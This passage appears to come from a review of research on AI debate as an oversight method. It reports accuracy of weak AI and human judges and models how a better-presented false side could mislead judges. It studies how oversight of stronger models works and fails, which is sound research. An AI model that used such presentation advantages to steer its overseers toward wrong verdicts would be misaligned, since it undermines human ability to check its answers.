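Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, compared with hearing only from the proposer, in three of five pairings of models and made no clear difference in the other two.

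Debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's points. Where debate failed, the judge tended to summarize the criticism without testing it. One judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. This explanation is tentative because it rests on just five pairings. If it also applies to people, a judge who cannot check the critic's points would gain little from them.

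In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested weak AI judges on expert-level questions with no hidden text. They used 620 cases in which two stronger models disagreed and one of them was right. After a debate, the judges were right 49.2% of the time on average, about the same as picking between the two models at random, though their accuracy ranged from 33% to 69% across sets of questions. They did better on average (57.0%) after reading separate explanations from the two models, and better still (62.1%) when the models tried to settle their disagreement together. Always siding with the stronger of the two models would have given 64.6%.

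Carro and colleagues found no reliable gain in accuracy from increasing a panel of AI judges from three models to seven. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but panels of copies of one model became slightly less accurate.

### How much bias an average can hide

The accuracy of human judges after these debates roughly indicates how much the evidence limited the influence of presentation. The table shows how the share of human judges who were right after a debate would change if the false side gained 0.37 in log-odds from better presentation, the effect that Liu and colleagues measured with detective stories. The calculation assumes that the two sides were equally well presented in the original experiments.

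| Debates | Right after the debate | Right if the false side presented better |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden stories, AI debaters with verified quotations | 88% | 84% |
| Hidden stories, human debaters with verified quotations | 84% | 78% |
| COVID-19 claims, AI debaters with cited sources | 70% | 62% |
| Unfamiliar science, AI debaters without quotations | 59% | 49% |

The same advantage in presentation that lowers accuracy by four points when judges have strong evidence would cancel the benefit of debate on the science topics. If each side gave the better presentation equally often, a researcher who recorded only average accuracy would not notice this bias.

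None of these experiments used claims that no human expert could verify, because the researchers needed to know the right answers. Such a test is now possible in mathematics, where a laboratory with a new, machine-checked AI proof could hold debates about the result before publishing it, while no human expert knows the answer. In a debate about the exponent of matrix multiplication, for example, the judges would have had to choose between 2 and 9/4.
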